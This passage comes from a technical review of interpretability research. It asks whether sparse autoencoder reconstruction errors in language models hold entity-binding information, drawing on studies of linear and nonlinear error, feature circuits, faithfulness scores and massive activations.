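of the lost component. With $s^2$ = 0.25 and $v$ = 0.01, this is 96% if every token has a mark but 2.4% if one in 1,000 does. A map that reads the whole activation would do better, since it can subtract some of what the other features contribute. Still, anyone looking for a lost pairing should fit the map to texts full of pairings, because a map fitted to web text could push a simple linear signal into the nonlinear part.

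The published percentages don't describe such texts, and they exclude the early tokens where short binding tests occur. Putting 200 tokens of filler before the list would fix the position mismatch. It would probably do little harm to the pairing, since filler hardly moved the order coordinate that Dai and colleagues found.

A few studies have partly examined whether the error contains binding information. The necessity test of Makelov and colleagues runs the model on the error alone, but only in the task about two names. Deshpande measured what linear readouts can recover from the reconstruction, but not from the error. Other researchers trained probes on SAE errors for statements such as "Bob: The city of Krasnodar is not in Russia", to detect arbitrary combinations such as whether exactly one of "Alice is speaking" and "the statement is true" holds. The probes at first did better on the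 error than on the original activation, but after the researchers switched to a better method of fitting them, the original activation gave the best results. The same reversal could easily happen with binding, and a badly fitted probe would then suggest that the pairings are in the error.

### What a larger dictionary would recover

Why would some of the error be linear and some not? Engels and colleagues propose that it has three sources:

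$$e = \sum_{i \text{ without a latent}} w_i y_i + \text{Dense}(x) + \text{Introduced}(x).$$

The sum covers features that the dictionary lacks, each with strength $w_i$. The dense part is anything in the activation that a few directions cannot represent, including noise. The introduced part comes from the SAE's mistakes on features it has learned. The paper conjectures that the linear error consists mostly of missing features and the dense part, and the nonlinear error mostly of the introduced part.

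To check this, they used an SAE's reconstructions as stand-in activations, so that they knew every feature. They hid some of the latents, added noise to the stand-ins to imitate the dense part, and added noise to the SAE's output to imitate its mistakes. Their estimates of the two parts correlated at 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts of noise they had added. The same check did not work on sums of random directions, so it depends on the features being arranged much as an SAE's latents are.

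If the autoencoder has no latent for a binding ID, that ID would be one of the missing features in the reconstruction error. Binding IDs that vary over many directions would behave like the dense part of the error. A latent that mixes list order with something else would introduce mistakes into the reconstruction.

These possibilities imply different results as dictionaries grow. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, with about 60 latents active, the linear error shrank in larger SAEs, but the nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant. The nonlinear FVU fell somewhat in other layers, though too few SAEs were available to be sure. Larger and smaller SAEs also reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly. A larger dictionary might therefore recover a pairing that merely lacks a latent, but probably not one that the SAE distorts.

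Changing the training text can have a similar effect. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares SAEs trained on clinical text with the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. The clinical SAEs left less error, and a smaller share of it was linear error, the part a linear map can predict. This fits the idea that linear error contains features too rare in general text to get a latent. The equivalent experiment for binding would be to train an SAE on text full of lists and check whether the pairing moves from the linear error into the reconstruction.

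However, the error does not divide so neatly into missing features and mistakes. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part of one SAE's error. The SAE trained on the linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on the nonlinear error left 59%. If the linear error were mostly a sparse sum of features that the original SAE had no latents for, a new SAE should have reconstructed it much better than that.

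They also replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a search that picks latents for each activation separately, and kept the number of active latents the same. This lowered the total FVU by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear FVU almost unchanged. So if the nonlinear error does consist of the SAE's mistakes, most of it probably comes from the dictionary's directions or the limit on active latents rather than from the encoder.

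Adding back either part of the error lowered the loss on ordinary text roughly in proportion to that part's size, perhaps slightly more for the linear part. An easy first test would be to run the same comparison on questions about Alice and Bob. If the SAE always drops the binding mark, adding back the linear error, but not the nonlinear error, should restore the correct answers.

### Errors in a grammatical task

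*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) keeps the error in the model and treats it as one more component to trace. The paper studies how Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B predict a verb after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like". The correct verb is "does", which agrees with "athlete" rather than "managers". To predict it, the model must represent which noun is singular and which is the subject, not just that the phrase contains one singular and one plural noun. The task is therefore related to binding, but it is easier for an SAE because subjects and verbs occur in almost every sentence of its training text.

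Marks and colleagues represented the model as a graph. Each latent at each token is a node, and so is each reconstruction error. They scored a node $a$ by its indirect effect,

$$\text{IE} = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a = a_{\text{patch}}) - m(x_{\text{clean}}),$$

where $x_{\text{clean}}$ is here the original text and $m$ is the difference in log probability between the two verb forms. The value $a_{\text{patch}}$ comes from a second text in which only the number of the subject has changed. An error node that was the same in both texts would have an effect of zero. A large effect therefore means that the error varies with the subject's number and that the model uses the difference. This is better evidence of usable information than a rise in loss after a splice, which could come from general damage.

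A circuit is the set of nodes whose effects exceed some threshold. To test one, Marks and colleagues set all other nodes to their averages and computed the fraction of the model's preference that remained, which they call faithfulness. About 100 nodes accounted for most of the preference in Pythia-70M and about 500 in Gemma 2 2B. But removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model, more than removing those of the attention and MLP outputs did.

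The residual-stream bottleneck that Lieberum and colleagues described for single splices helps explain the difference, and here the removal is repeated at successive layers. If each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers kept 97% of some component, only 45% would remain at the end. Node counts also understate the errors, because each error node is a whole vector, while a latent is one number.

However, the errors alone do not sustain the model's performance, since Marks and colleagues eliminated it by removing only a few latents from the circuit while leaving every error in place. Some of those latents represent a noun phrase's number and stay active until the phrase ends. In a stricter test, Delisle and Tan changed five latents in each model and counted a success only if the verb preference flipped when the new values came from a sentence with a different subject, but not when they came from one with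 a different second noun. This worked in 64 to 65% of cases in Gemma 2 2B. So at least for subject and verb, latents in this model carry much of the information about which noun matters.

### Unfinished computation

A replication of the agreement circuit in Gemma 2 2B shows how easily faithfulness scores can mislead. A circuit of about 1,000 nodes had an average faithfulness of 0.833, but the average fell to 0.526 on the examples in which the full model clearly favored the right verb (about 16,400 of 50,500). The circuit worked well on roughly half of these examples and failed almost completely on the rest.

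The first average was high because the score divides by the difference between the full model's preference and the ablated model's, which can be small. Suppose the preference is 0.2 with the full model, 0.1 after ablation and 1.1 with the circuit. The score is then (1.1 − 0.1)/(0.2 − 0.1), or 10. One such example among nineteen others that score 0.35 raises the average to 0.83. Marks and colleagues divide average preferences instead of averaging the ratios, so this should affect their figures less. A recovered fraction for binding could be distorted in the same way if the intact model barely prefers London to Paris in some of the texts.

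The researchers used the filtered examples to test the hypothesis that the model builds some features over several layers. An SAE for an early layer might have no latent for a half-built feature, which would then be part of the error until the feature is complete. The likely candidate for such a feature was a latent for "plural subject" at layer 18.

One experiment set the residual-stream errors at the last token to their averages in all but the last two layers, which reduced faithfulness to 0.13. Then restoring about 25 important latents at layers 18 and 19 to their original values raised faithfulness to between 0.75 and 0.85. This suggests that much of the errors' effect passes through those latents.

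But this result doesn't establish that the errors contain unfinished features. Restoring a later result would repair the model equally well if the errors contained ordinary features that the SAEs had missed, or if removing the errors had only made the activations too unusual for later layers to process. The second explanation is weaker, because copying an error from the other text also shifts the verb, and an error that only kept activations normal should not do that. The researchers hoped to settle this with dictionaries shared across layers but couldn't train good ones. Another option would be to copy only the linear or only the nonlinear error between the two texts and see which one shifts the verb.

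If a pairing can be only partly formed at one layer, the SAE there may lose it even though the SAE a few layers later has a clean latent for the complete pairing. Splicing only at the earlier layer would then make SAEs in general look worse at preserving binding than they are.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) replaces a model's MLPs with a related kind of dictionary, and its graphs also contain error nodes. These nodes feed into others but have no inputs, so a path that reaches one can't be traced further back. With the best dictionary for an 18-layer model, about 80% of the input to the important nodes came from features rather than errors, but only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the words of the prompt.

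A pairing can be missing from such a graph without being in any error node. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed, so their graphs show what information a head moved but not why it attended to that position. For a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but did not show how the model connected B with 1945. They mention binding IDs as one possible mechanism. A graph with few errors is therefore no evidence that its features include the pairing.

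### Feature integration

Of the proposals, *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) comes closest to a claim about binding. It suggests that activations represent both which concepts are present and how they combine, and that ordinary SAEs miss much of the information about how they combine. For example, "surprise" suggests joy when combined with "birthday" and anxiety when combined with "diagnosis".

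To test this, Claflin trained a TopK SAE with 50,000 latents on layer 16 of OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second network to predict the SAE's error from its latents. The network has a linear part and a part built from products of latents,

$$\sum_i w_i f_i + b \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{i<j} (v_i \odot v_j)\, f_i f_j,$$

where $f_i$ is the value of latent $i$, $w_i$ and $v_i$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Further layers turn the products into a prediction of the error.

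The second network reduced the error by 23%. Its linear part contributed 95.5% of that correction, and the products, which would be the evidence for integration, contributed 4.5%. An SAE's decoder already computes a linear function of the latents, so a single, better-fitted decoder could have made the linear correction. Claflin likewise suggests that a much larger SAE could learn some of these linear combinations.

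Training both networks together reduced the error by 41.3% relative to an ordinary SAE and brought the spliced model's output probabilities closer to the original model's. However, the added network holds about a third of the combined system's 496 million parameters. A comparison with an ordinary SAE of the same total size would show how much of the gain comes from the extra parameters.

Claflin also looked for effects on behavior. Another SAE, trained on the product part, had 7,500 latents, one of which responded strongly to combinations of formality and emotion. Changing that latent's value affected formal and casual words differently depending on how emotional they were (F = 5.06, p = 0.027). This evidence is modest, given that the latent was chosen from thousands for its response to those same combinations. The experiment also involved no entities with attributes.

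The design has a more basic limit for lost pairings, because the second network takes only the latents as input and can't recover anything they don't determine. In the toy SAE with one active latent, the London latent has the value 4 whichever person lives there. No function of that value, even one that includes products, can predict whether the missing mark is +0.5 or −0.5. The linear map that Engels and colleagues used takes the original activation as input, so it would find the mark.

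Comparing the two methods could therefore show whether the latents keep the pairing. If a network that reads only the latents can predict the binding part of the error, the SAE has kept the pairing but decodes it badly. If only a map from the original activation can predict that part, the latents have lost the pairing. Claflin's products might help in the first case, for instance if latents for "London" and "second person" are both active but the model adds another vector when they occur together.

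### When one direction uses up the latents

An SAE can also lose a pairing for reasons unrelated to how the model represents it. Delisle and Tan found that at the few tokens with massive activations, SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B used about 63 of their 64 active latents on directions that overlap with the dominant one, leaving about one latent for everything else at the token.

A single latent along the dominant direction would have been enough, but TopK training doesn't favor it. Two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with a value of 10, add up to (12, 0) because their second components cancel. One latent along the first axis with a value of 12 gives the same result. A penalty on the sum of the latent values would favor the single latent, since its total is 12 rather than 20, but TopK limits only how many latents are active.

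The overlap can be slight, since Delisle and Tan count any latent with a squared cosine similarity of at least 0.01 to the dominant direction. Such a latent could also represent something else. But almost none of the partly aligned latents reappeared when Delisle and Tan retrained the SAE from a different random start, so they are unlikely to represent stable features such as a place in a list.

If a token that carries a pairing also had a massive activation, most of the pairing could end up in the reconstruction error, even if it was encoded simply. Bogdan and Lindsey read characters' traits from the periods that end sentences, so anyone testing an SAE on those periods should first check whether any have unusually large activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, massive activations occur mainly at the first token of a text, where there is nothing to bind yet. Leaving that token out reduced the dominant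 direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stayed at 99.7% without the first token.

Massive activations explain only a limited part of the error in most models. In every model tested except Qwen-2.5-7B, handling the dominant direction separately reduced the remaining error by at most 4.9%. Even in Qwen, where it helped most, about 22% of the variance outside that direction remained unexplained. In GPT-2, most of the improvement came from tokens without massive activations.

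They probably explain even less of the error that Engels and colleagues analyzed. In the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs used in that analysis, the FVU outside the dominant direction is typically only 2 to 5% higher than the overall FVU. Engels and colleagues also left out the first 200 tokens of each passage, so they excluded the position where Llama's massive activations mainly occur.
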